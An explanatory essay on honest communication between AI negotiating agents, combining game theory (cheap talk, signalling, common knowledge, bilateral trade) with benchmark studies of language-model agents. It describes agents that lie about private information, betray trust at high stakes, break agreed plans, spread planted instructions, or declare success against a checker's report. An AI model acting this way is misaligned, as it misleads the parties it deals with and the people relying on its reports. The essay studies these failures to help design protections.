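# How AI agents reach shared understanding in negotiation when some of them may be lying

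## Why an agent's word may carry no information

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that sends messages and takes actions on behalf of a person or a firm. Some firms now use agents to negotiate. The software company Pactum, for example, runs agents that bargain with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, within fixed limits. People still negotiate for the suppliers, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension. Each agent would then have to rely on the other's messages to learn what the other firm has, wants and intends, and either might have a reason to lie. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have worked on this problem since the 1970s.

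Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent asks a heater manufacturer's sales agent how well a new model sold in other shops, and whether the manufacturer can meet a deadline of 1 October. The sales agent replies that the model sold very well, that 8,000 units would be a sensible order and that the manufacturer can meet the deadline. The retailer orders 8,000. The heaters leave the factory on 1 October and arrive on the 9th, because "deadline" means the dispatch date in the manufacturer's systems and the arrival date in the retailer's. By spring most of the heaters are still in the warehouse. The model had sold badly everywhere, and the sales agent had figures showing this when it replied.

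Nobody lied about the deadline. The two agents used one word for two things, and Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen even when both sides fill in the same structured form, since a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can have a different working meaning at each firm. The failure is silent: each agent acts on its own reading and sees nothing wrong. The claim about sales is another matter. The retailer's agent understood it perfectly, and it was false. A shared glossary would have saved the delivery date and done nothing about the sales figures. A penalty for lying might have kept the sales agent honest about the figures, but the heaters would still have come late. (The two problems can meet, since a dishonest agent may exploit an ambiguous word on purpose.)

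The definition of lying is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition is stating something you do not believe, intending someone else to believe it. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) leaves out the intention and defines a lie as a message that the sender believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. It defines deception separately, as leaving the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. So a knowingly false sales pitch that every buyer discounts correctly is a lie that deceives nobody, and a receiver who ignores all messages cannot be deceived. Sobel's definition of lying is easier to apply to software, because an investigator can compare an agent's records with the messages it sent, whereas its intentions are much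 harder to establish.

### Types, and how a liar hides among them

The sales figures in the example are private information, because one agent has them and the other cannot observe them. Game theorists call all of an agent's private information its "type". In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies this idea to AI systems, defining an agent's type as whatever it alone receives at the start, such as its abilities, its goal or its system prompt (the standing instructions from its operator). The other agents have only a prior, the probabilities they assign to each type before anyone speaks.

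A hidden adversary is an agent that looks cooperative but aims to exploit or disrupt the others. The term covers different cases. A self-interested liar wants a deal and lies to get better terms. Its owner may not know, because an agent can arrive at a deceptive bargaining strategy while it runs, without being told to. A saboteur wants the deal or the group to fail and may accept losses to achieve that. A compromised agent has an honest owner, but an outsider has planted instructions in something it read. Such instructions can copy themselves from agent to agent, and Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts to plant them within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The threat of lost profit may restrain a self-interested liar but gives a saboteur little reason to stop, and knowing who owns an agent helps little if someone else is controlling it.

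Whether agents reveal their types depends on the equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In an example from *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a company called Rayco wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco thinks the two cases are equally likely. If her ability is high, Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job, which would overwhelm her, and 1 from the undemanding one. She therefore tells Rayco the truth, and Rayco believes her. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types behave differently and so reveal which type they are.

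If the demanding job instead pays so well that Sally gets 2 from it even when her ability is low, and the other payoffs stay the same, both types want Rayco to think they have high ability. Both will claim it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which the types behave alike. Rayco gets 1 from an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 from a less able one in the undemanding job and 0 from either mismatch. Since the two types are equally likely, it expects 0.5 from offering the demanding job and 1.5 from offering the undemanding one. It therefore offers everyone the undemanding job, and the able Sally gets 0 even though she told the truth.

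The result depends on the proportion of applicants with high ability. With the same payoffs, if more than three quarters had high ability, Rayco would do better to give everyone the demanding job, and a low-ability Sally would receive her payoff of 2 because most other applicants were able. Garrido-Merchán describes a similar case in which weak firms can safely enter a market because most entrants are strong. Likewise, a hidden adversary is more likely to be believed when more of the agents around it are honest.

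### Three kinds of message

Sally's statement about her ability is cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not directly affect her payoff, it binds nobody, and it cannot be checked. Cheap talk is believable when the sender would lose by misleading the receiver. Even then, it is not guaranteed to convey information. If Rayco ignores whatever Sally says, she may as well speak at random, and if she does, Rayco is right to ignore her. Theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided that Rayco knew the code. They consider babbling an absurd prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to lie. That seems right, and agents trained on human text also share most of a language.

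A costly signal is an act that is worthwhile for an honest sender but not for a liar, who would lose more by imitating it than the lie would gain. The standard example, from the economist Michael Spence, is education. Able workers find a degree easier to get, so employers can infer ability from it. A costly signal can also solve Sally's second predicament. Suppose Rayco gives the demanding job only to people who have finished a course that takes 1.5 in effort. An able Sally takes the course, because 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 is better than 0. A less able Sally does not, because the same 0.5 is worse than the 1 she gets from the undemanding job. Any effort between 1 and 2 would separate them, but a course that takes 1.5 uses up most of the able Sally's gain of 2. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) shows that such waste is typical. In the standard model, every type except the lowest puts extra effort into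 the signal to avoid being taken for the type below.

Hard evidence is information whose truth the receiver can check. It is believable because a sender cannot produce proof of a fact that isn't true. Sobel notes that a pianist can prove a certain level of skill by playing, but cannot prove that she is no better than that, since she may be playing badly on purpose. Where senders can prove their exact type and all of them want to look as good as possible, even silence is informative. The best type shows its proof, the best of those remaining then does the same to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on. Much of the theory assumes either that senders can say anything or that they can withhold information but never lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies the case in between, where senders can lie but doing so lowers their payoff.

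### How much can plain talk convey?

Sally's interests either matched Rayco's or clashed with them. Most negotiations fall somewhere in between, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of these cases. For the heater firms, let θ be the best order for the retailer, as a share of 10,000 units. The sales agent knows θ. The retailer's agent knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and it picks an order y after hearing the sales agent's message. The retailer's loss is (y − θ)², so it wants y to equal θ. The manufacturer's loss is (y − θ − b)², so it wants y to equal θ + b, where b is its bias. Let b = 0.1, and let both sides know this. Both firms want a bigger order when the heater sells well, but the manufacturer always wants 1,000 more heaters than the retailer does.

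Exact reports cannot be credible here. If the retailer's agent believed every number, a sales agent that knew θ to be 0.5 would report 0.6. If the retailer's agent learned to subtract 0.1, the sales agent would report 0.7. Whatever the discount, the sales agent would exaggerate by 0.1 more. Farrell and Rabin point out that talk can still be useful, because a message can carry information without being precise.

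So let there be only two messages, "low" for θ below some cutoff c and "high" for θ above it. On hearing "low", the retailer's agent knows only that θ lies between 0 and c, and its best order is the midpoint, c/2. On hearing "high" it orders (1 + c)/2. For the sales agent to have no reason to cheat, it must be indifferent between the two messages when θ is exactly c. Its ideal order at that point is c + b, which therefore has to lie halfway between the two orders:

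(c + b) − c/2 = (1 + c)/2 − (c + b)

This gives c = 1/2 − 2b. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) uses the same method for any number of messages.

With b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3 and the orders are 0.15 and 0.65, or 1,500 and 6,500 heaters. A sales agent that knows θ is 0.2 would like an order of 0.3. Saying "low" gets 0.15, which is 0.15 too small, and saying "high" gets 0.65, which is 0.35 too large, so the agent truthfully says "low". It would exaggerate a little if it could, but the only exaggeration available is too large to benefit it. "Low" is also more precise than "high", since it narrows θ to a range of 0.3 rather than 0.7, as one might expect when the sender is known to prefer larger orders.

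A third message is impossible here because the same indifference condition makes each interval 4b, or 0.4, longer than the one before it. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the available length is only 1. In general, N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium in their model has this form, with the sender in effect reporting only which interval the truth lies in. Their theorem was correct, but their proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

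Two crude messages cut the receiver's expected loss by 63 per cent. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses this model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models, gives that loss as the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12. Without any talk, the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With two messages, it is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. The table shows the best result that talk can achieve at other biases.

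| Bias b | Most messages possible | Cutoffs | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | none needed | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At b = 1/4 the cutoff 1/2 − 2b reaches zero and the "low" interval disappears. At that value and above, only babbling remains, so the retailer's agent orders 5,000 heaters whatever it hears. The firms' interests are still far from fully opposed, since both want more heaters when demand is higher, but they differ too much for even a simple report of "low" or "high" demand to be believable.

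The sender loses by this too. Its expected loss is the receiver's plus b², so at b = 0.1 it loses about 0.041 with two messages, against 0.01 if the retailer's agent always knew the truth. On average, the manufacturer would do better with an agent that could not lie. Its agent can't achieve this by promising to be honest, because the promise would also be cheap talk.

A richer language doesn't help either. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the number of usable messages depends on b alone, so a sales agent that writes ten persuasive pages conveys no more in equilibrium than one that picks between two words. Real agents may not be in equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less, and question each other less, than the theory suggests they should. The retailer's agent in the opening story believed a sales pitch and did worse than if it had ignored it.

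The model also assumes that the receiver knows b, which it does not when the adversary is hidden. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies receivers who are unsure of a sender's motives and can judge only by its record. Accurate reports build a reputation, and the sender may at some point gain by exploiting that reputation to deceive. Reid and colleagues describe the same pattern among AI agents as "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent earns trust over many small dealings and defects when the stakes are highest. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, particularly just before a large deal.

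Nine cases follow. In the first, honest agents can only talk, and they still misunderstand each other. In the second, they haggle by making offers that the other side can accept or refuse, and in the third, they promise what they will do next. In the fourth, the receiver can pay for evidence to check a claim. In the fifth, agents stake money, which makes a false claim expensive, and in the sixth, they vote as a group, so honest members can outnumber the liars. In the last three, agents can read source code to see how another agent will decide, use sealed hardware to confirm which program is running, or use signed identities to establish who sent a message.

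## Honest agents that still misunderstand each other

The heaters reached the retailer eight days late because two honest agents read "deadline" differently. People constantly misunderstand each other this way, but they usually notice while they are still talking. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) explain how in *Grounding in Communication*. Common ground is what the parties to a conversation know and know that they share, and grounding is how they add to it together.

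In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan's first sentence only presented a question. He had not succeeded in asking it until Barbara showed that she understood, and her "have a car?" showed that she didn't yet. Every contribution to a conversation needs a presentation by the speaker and an acceptance by the listener, with any necessary repairs in between. The speaker and listener move on when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

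How much confirmation is enough depends on the purpose. "Uh huh" will do for gossip, but callers to British directory enquiries, who needed every digit right, repeated the number back more than 70 per cent of the time. Repeating the date would not have exposed the misunderstanding about the heaters, because both agents could say "1 October" and mean different things. Another technique that Clark and Brennan describe would have worked, in which the listener describes the same thing in different words. If the retailer's agent had replied "so they will be in our warehouse by the 1st?", the manufacturer's agent could have corrected the mistake.

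People often skip such checks to keep their joint effort low. This works face to face because a puzzled look is effortless and immediate. Email has no equivalent and only lets people reread messages and revise them before sending. Agents that exchange text are in much the same position.

A listener can also accept a message sincerely and still misunderstand it. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, reanalysed 128 conversations in which one person describes a route to another whose map is slightly different. In their example, the speaker's map has two parked vans and the listener's has only one. The speaker says to go to the parked van, and the listener agrees but has the other van in mind. Li and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5, to record how each side interpreted some 13,000 such references. Full misunderstandings were rare, but the two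 sides regularly differed over landmarks that appeared twice on one map and once on the other. A plausible reason is that a listener with no van on the map says so, while a listener with one van has no reason to suspect a second. The same may be true of the heater firms, since each had exactly one thing called a deadline.

Abbaschian (2026) argues in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* that a misunderstanding does the most harm when neither party notices it. Abbaschian also argues that AI agents make unnoticed misunderstandings more likely, because each agent added between two people removes a chance to ask what was meant.

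### Why no number of acknowledgements is enough

Even if the agents check everything, each check is another utterance that has to be understood. Alan has to understand Barbara's "have a car?", and Barbara has to understand his "yeah". Clark and Brennan noticed that this could go on forever. Computer scientists had met the same regress in the 1970s, in machines that have to act together over an unreliable link. Jim Gray's 1978 version, the coordinated attack problem, was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable, according to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026).

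The explanation depends on what each party knows about the other's knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) makes this idea precise. Let φ be a fact. Eφ means that everyone in the group knows φ, E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fact is common knowledge if Eᵏφ holds for every k.

These levels can make a practical difference. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that somebody is muddy. But Alice cannot rule out that her own forehead is clean and Bob sees no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows this. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice infers from Bob's "no" that he can see mud, which must be hers. Bob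 reasons in the same way, and both say yes the second time. Both already knew what their father announced, but without the announcement they would have kept saying no indefinitely.

In the coordinated attack problem, two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have not agreed on a plan in advance, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger.

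General A sends "attack at dawn", and the messenger gets through. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not attack yet. B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives, so A now knows that B knows. But B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B realises that A would not attack without it, so B will not attack either. A acknowledges the acknowledgement, which reassures B, but now A cannot tell whether this third message arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but whoever sent the latest message is always in doubt, so the generals fail to coordinate even if every messenger gets through.

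This shows that one obvious procedure fails. To show that every procedure fails, suppose that some procedure works, and take the case in which the generals attack after the fewest messages are delivered.

1. The sender of the last message to arrive attacks without hearing anything further. If the enemy had captured that messenger and all later ones, the sender would have seen exactly the same things, and so would have attacked anyway.
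2. A working procedure never lets one general attack alone. The other general must therefore attack as well, even though the last message never came.
3. The generals then attack after one delivery fewer, which contradicts the assumption that they had already used the fewest possible.

The fewest possible deliveries must therefore be zero, and with no deliveries B has never heard of the plan. So the only procedures that never send a general into battle alone are those under which nobody ever attacks. Halpern and Moses explained this result by proving that generals who are guaranteed to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack, and that communication cannot create common knowledge of anything when messages can always go missing. *Common knowledge revisited* explains that, to gain common knowledge, each party would have to learn infinitely many new facts.

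Reliable delivery is not quite enough for common knowledge either. If every message arrives either at once or after ε seconds, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another ε seconds, so the agents never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock, a message that carries its sending time and is certain to arrive within ε seconds becomes common knowledge ε seconds after it is sent.

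Firms and computers coordinate all the time by settling for less than the guarantee that the theorem rules out. Suppose each messenger has a one in ten chance of capture, independently of the others. If General A sends five with the same message and attacks regardless, and B attacks if any of them arrives, A will attack alone on average once in 100,000 nights. Clark and Brennan similarly require only that people understand each other "well enough for current purposes." In conversation, the regress usually ends when the listener answers the question, because a sensible answer shows that the listener understood it. General A learns whether B got the message only when the attack begins, which is too late to repair a misunderstanding.

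The problem also assumes that a message means the same thing to both generals. That is not always true of agents built on language models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes messages whose meaning drifts from one exchange to the next, with no obvious error at any single step. As with "deadline", a fixed format does not help if each agent's model decides what the words mean.

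### Sharing a pool of resources

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) measured how well pairs of language-model agents turn talk into joint action. In each of a game's four rounds, two agents draw on a shared pool, for example 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each agent has its own budget and three private projects, such as one that needs 1 stone and 5 wood and earns 9 points. Each can send up to five messages before both submit their purchases at the same time. If together they ask for more of any resource than the pool contains, both score nothing for that round.

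Yao and colleagues varied how far the agents' goals conflicted. With fully compatible goals, both agents could earn their individual maximum at once. At the other extreme, the best joint score was only about half the sum of those maxima. In some games one agent lost its memory of earlier rounds, and in some the projects changed every round. The researchers ran 720 games, or 2,880 rounds, pairing three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash) with each other and with copies of themselves. They used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it saw both sides' projects, so hard arithmetic alone could not explain a poor result.

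Talk raised joint efficiency, the pair's combined score as a share of the best possible, from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent when goals conflicted most and from 56.8 to 87.2 per cent when they were compatible, though the silent games paired each model only with itself. Agents with compatible goals need to talk because there may be several good plans, and they can still collide if each follows a different one. The gain under conflict also fits the theory of cheap talk, since both agents lose from a collision and so have some reason to be informative.

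Even when the agents could talk, 15.7 per cent of rounds in the 720 games ended in over-demand and a score of zero. This happened in 24.7 per cent of rounds where goals conflicted most and 6.9 per cent where they were compatible. Pairs usually recovered, with a positive score in 83.3 per cent of the rounds that followed an over-demand, and 81.7 per cent of games included at least one round with the best possible joint result. Pairing different models, which will often happen when different firms negotiate, did not hurt results. Under strong conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini reached 79.8 per cent efficiency together, compared with 63.7 and 68.2 per cent respectively when each was paired with a copy of itself.

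Yao and colleagues identify four ways pairs fell short. One is a lack of shared history. When one agent lost its memory between rounds, the share of rounds with the best result fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, though Sonnet, which tended to use more of its available messages, did slightly better. Shared history could also do harm, because agents stuck to early proposals. In 29.2 per cent of the 339 rounds where a pair avoided a collision but missed the best result, the pair repeated its previous purchases. Agents also fell back on equal splits, which look fair but ignore the two sides' different needs. About half of these splits missed the best result.

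The remaining failure is losing track of what the two sides have agreed. In one game an agent proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood and leaving its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted and bought its share. The proposer then recalculated its purchase, found that 2 stone and 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, for 18 points instead of 9, and bought those. Together they had asked for 12 units of wood when only 10 were available, so both scored nothing.

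Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia". In its private notes, the proposer recalled part of the conversation, the stone that its partner would take "as discussed", but it didn't mention the 2 wood. Greed is a poor explanation, because an agent that remembered the whole deal and expected its partner to keep it would have known that it would earn 9 by keeping its word and nothing by buying all the wood. Temptation is a better explanation in other games, such as one where an agent proposed a split, saw its partner accept, and then openly went back on it in the last message.

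### What happened when nothing was private

Yao and colleagues tested whether these failures would disappear if each agent could see what the other needed. In 120 further games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, both agents received both sets of projects before they started talking.

| Measure | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds lost to over-demand | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
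| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds in which the agents held incompatible pictures of the task | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an equal split that missed the best result | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Poor but safe purchases repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds in which an agent broke a stated plan without warning | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Letting agents see each other's projects nearly eliminated confusion about the task and made equal splits less common. Agents were more likely to settle on an early plan and stay with it, perhaps because they saw less left to discuss. But they broke their stated plans almost as often as before. An agent that can see its partner's projects knows what the partner wants, but still has to rely on the partner's word about what the partner will buy. A mechanism that made every statement about private information truthful would therefore have done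 little to reduce broken plans.

Instructions to the agents had mixed effects. In a smaller set of 20 games between Qwen and Sonnet, telling both agents to share their projects first cut over-demand from 28.7 to 17.5 per cent of rounds. Telling them instead to reason about the other side's goals lowered the share of rounds with the best result from 20.7 to 16.3 per cent.

### Failure without a motive

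These agents were not purely cooperative, because Yao and colleagues told each one to maximise its own score. The sample reply that showed agents how to format their answers also included the private thought "I should bluff". Some of the broken plans may therefore have been deliberate, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet separated failures of understanding from rational defection.

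In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) tested pairs of agents that had no motive to lie, because they succeeded or failed together. The pairs worked on four puzzles that gave each agent different information or different tools. In one, an agent describes abstract shapes to a partner that has to put them in order. In another, one agent can place only crosses on a three-by-three grid and the other only noughts, and they have to reproduce a pattern that both can see. Across 400 conversations, pairs of GPT-4o agents succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time, ranging from 34 per cent on the abstract shapes to 80 per cent on spotting differences between two scenes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but they show that agents can fail often even when they have nothing to gain from failing.

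Some failures look like dishonesty from the outside. In one grid puzzle, a checking tool reported that one difference remained, but both agents declared that the grids "perfectly match" and blamed the discrepancy on an error in the checker. Hernandez and Wilson sorted 1,621 failures into six types. The largest type, at 34.7 per cent, was lapses in checking progress, such as claiming success too early. These lapses were more common in successful conversations, probably because agents that checked more often had more chances to get a check wrong. Ignoring feedback was a much better sign of failure, appearing in 78.5 per cent of failed conversations and 21.5 per cent of successful ones.

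Better prompts can prevent some of these misunderstandings. Hernandez and Wilson added instructions to both agents' prompts, telling them, for example, to trust tool results over intuition and to confirm shared understanding before going on. The success rate rose to 70.5 per cent over 200 new conversations. The gain was statistically significant overall but not for any single puzzle.

Larger groups have similar problems. *AgentsNet* (2025) tests networks of agents that can message only their neighbours. It reports that some agents chose a strategy in their private reasoning and followed it without telling anyone. Others agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, or accepted false information from a neighbour without question. These failures happened without saboteurs, which matters for the later case on group agreement, where saboteurs are present.

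### What a broken plan proves

A broken plan is weaker evidence of bad faith if honest agents often break plans too. The best available figure for how often they do comes from the resource game, where at least one agent broke a stated plan without warning in 17.1 per cent of all rounds, and in 41.7 per cent of the rounds that ended in over-demand. These numbers are rough. A language model did the labelling, and its agreement with human labellers was fair but imperfect. It also counted statements as loose as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" as plans. The labels don't show which of the two agents broke the plan, so the rate for a single agent is between 9 and 17 per cent. Some of those breaches may have been deliberate, which would make the honest rate lower still.

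Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 agents are hidden adversaries that break every plan, and that 10 per cent of honest agents break their plans in a given round. That makes 50 adversaries and 95 honest agents, so only about a third of the plan-breakers are adversaries. If the adversaries break their plans only half the time, the share falls to about a fifth. Repeated breaches are stronger evidence that an agent is an adversary, but not as strong as multiplying the probabilities from each round would suggest, because an honest agent that is confused in one round may well be confused in the same way in the next.

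Comparing an agent's records with its messages, a test that seems to follow from Sobel's definition of lying, can also raise false alarms. The records of the two grid-puzzle agents would show that they announced a perfect match after the checker reported a difference, which looks like a lie. But they had explained the report away, and if they believed their explanation, the announcement was a mistake.

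Agents jump to conclusions about each other. In one round of the resource game, an agent wrote in its private notes, "They lied to me!", because its partner had talked about silicon and then bought fiber. It then told the partner that it was leaning towards fiber, but bought 9 units of silicon, and the round ended in over-demand. Abbaschian describes how people read an unclear message as hostility or manipulation, which makes the misunderstanding harder to repair. Here the suspicious agent also broke its stated plan, whether in retaliation or out of confusion, and so gave its partner the same reason for suspicion.

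Asking who gained from a breach helps a little in telling lies from mistakes. The agent that bought all the wood hurt itself as much as its partner, so it probably wasn't lying for its own gain. But a saboteur that wanted the round to fail could have made the same purchase. In a population of honest but forgetful agents, a saboteur can also claim that it lost track of the plan, which is believable because most agents that say so are telling the truth.

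## A buyer and a seller who hide their price limits

Suppose the retailer will pay up to $90 for a heater and the manufacturer will accept $60 or more. These limits are called reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both firms better off. The price they agree on determines how they split the $30 difference, called the surplus. At $62, the retailer gets $28 of the surplus and the manufacturer gets $2.

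Each agent's limit is private, and each can gain if the other misjudges it. If the retailer's agent believed the manufacturer's floor was $85, it would pay $85 rather than go without, so the manufacturer's agent has a reason to claim that floor whatever its true floor is. The retailer's agent has a similar reason to claim it can't go above $65. If both stand by these claims, they lose a deal worth $30.

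A seller's bare claim about its floor, the lowest price it will accept, is cheap talk, because a seller with any floor would make the same claim. Haggling adds offers, which the other side can accept. A seller that asks for $85 risks losing a buyer who would have paid $80, and a seller with a low floor loses more from a failed sale than one with a high floor. Sellers with low floors therefore have a reason to ask for less, so an offer can carry information about the floor that a bare claim cannot.

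### How far each side exaggerates

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, worked out how much exaggeration to expect. In their game, which economists call a double auction, the buyer and the seller each name a price without seeing the other's. They trade at the midpoint of the two prices if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, and otherwise they don't trade. Let v be the buyer's limit and c the seller's. The two limits are independent, each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own.

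If both named their true limits, every profitable trade would happen. But a buyer who knows the seller is honest earns more on average by bidding below its own limit v. A bid of b leads to a trade whenever the seller's limit c is below b, which has probability b. Raising the bid slightly wins a few more trades, each worth v − b to the buyer, but raises the price by half the increase in every trade the buyer would have won anyway. The two effects balance when v − b = b/2, so the best bid is 2v/3. A buyer with a limit of 0.9 bids 0.6 and expects a profit of 0.27, compared with about 0.20 from an honest bid.

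The seller has the same temptation. When each side allows for the other's exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which both follow a straight-line rule:

seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

The seller's asks now spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12, so only the part of a bid above 1/4 wins any trades. The balance becomes v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, and solving for b confirms the buyer's rule, b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The same reasoning confirms the seller's rule.

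They trade when the buyer's bid, 2v/3 + 1/12, is at least the seller's asking price, 2c/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to v − c ≥ 1/4. For example, a buyer with a limit of 0.8 bids 0.617. A seller with a limit of 0.5 asks for 0.583, and they trade at 0.6. A seller with a limit of 0.6 asks for 0.65, and they don't trade, although a trade would have produced a combined gain of 0.2.

Let d be the gap v − c. For positive gaps its probability density is 1 − d, so small gaps are more common than large ones. If every profitable trade happened, the expected gain would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Only trades with a gap of at least 1/4 happen, so the integral starts at 1/4 and the expected gain is 9/64. The traders therefore get 27/32 of the possible gains, or 84.4 per cent, and lose 15.6 per cent. They miss 44 per cent of the profitable trades, but those trades have the smallest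 gains.

Both sides misstate their limits in this equilibrium, but neither deceives the other. Each knows the other's pricing rule and can work out the limit from the price, so a buyer that sees an ask of 0.65 can infer that the seller's limit is 0.6. In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, a biased sender could reveal only a range. Here each side can infer the other's exact limit, but too late to make a trade that their prices have ruled out. If they could reopen the bidding after seeing each other's prices, they would have a reason to exaggerate more the first time.

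*Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes infinitely many equilibria besides the straight-line one, some of which capture none of the gains from trade. For instance, if the seller always asks for 1 and the buyer always bids 0, neither can do better by changing alone. People seem to avoid such inefficient equilibria. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which human bargainers captured much of the available gain and behaved roughly as the straight-line rules predict.

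### Why better rules cannot save every trade

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no form of bargaining can make every profitable trade happen, so neither several rounds of bidding nor a neutral broker could recover all of the missing 15.6 per cent. Their theorem assumes that the two limits are independent, that each can fall anywhere within its range, and that the ranges overlap, so that neither side can be sure a profitable trade exists. It also assumes that both sides pursue their own interests, that either may stay away if it expects to lose, and that nobody else puts in money.

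The theorem covers every possible negotiation because of an argument called the revelation principle. A broker can reproduce the outcome of any negotiation in equilibrium by asking both sides for their limits in confidence, working out what each would have done in the original negotiation, and carrying out the result. Lying to this broker would have the same effect as negotiating as if one had a different limit. Neither side can gain from that, because in equilibrium each was already doing the best it could. So it is enough to study brokers to whom neither side can gain by lying.

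Getting honest reports costs the broker money. A buyer understates its limit because doing so lowers the price. The broker can remove this incentive by charging the buyer c, the lowest limit at which the trade would still have gone through. It likewise pays the seller v, the highest floor at which the trade would still have gone through. Now neither side's report affects its own price, but the broker loses the entire surplus, v − c, on every trade. With limits between 0 and 1, the expected loss is 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

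They also showed that, for these limits, no rules give the traders more than the 84.4 per cent they get in the straight-line equilibrium. A broker that maximises its own profit does worse for the traders, because it allows a trade only when the gap is at least 1/2. By the same integral as before, this loses half of the possible gains.

A fixed price avoids the problem when the ranges don't overlap. If the seller's limit is always below 0.5 and the buyer's is always above it, they can trade at 0.5 every time without revealing anything. When both limits run from 0 to 1, a fixed price of 0.5 still makes honesty safe, since lying can only make a trader miss a good deal or accept a bad one. But it misses every trade in which both limits are on the same side of 0.5, so it captures 75 per cent of the gains. Complete honesty therefore means giving up about nine percentage points of the gains compared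 with the best rules.

Computer scientists were studying which negotiation rules reward lying long before language models existed. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991), in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, found that agents could benefit from lying in some versions of a task where they rearrange blocks. In their related work, *The case of the lying postman*, agents have letters to deliver and can walk less by exchanging them. An agent can lie by hiding a letter or inventing a decoy. Hiding a letter makes its own round look shorter, so it appears to need the exchange less and can hold out for better terms, much as a buyer does by understating its limit. This can help the agent when the rules allow mixed deals, in which a weighted lottery decides who delivers what. A decoy never helps if the roads form a tree, with only one route between any two places. The rules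 can therefore remove the reward for some lies, but which lies depends on the task.

### Language models that know more and earn less

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models play a longer version of the double auction. Two copies of the same model haggled over one of ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice or a can of tuna. They had up to six rounds, and in each round both sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's bid met or exceeded the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint between the two prices. If they never agreed, both scored zero.

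Five models played 80 games in each of four conditions: both agents knew both price limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit still knew the range it came from.

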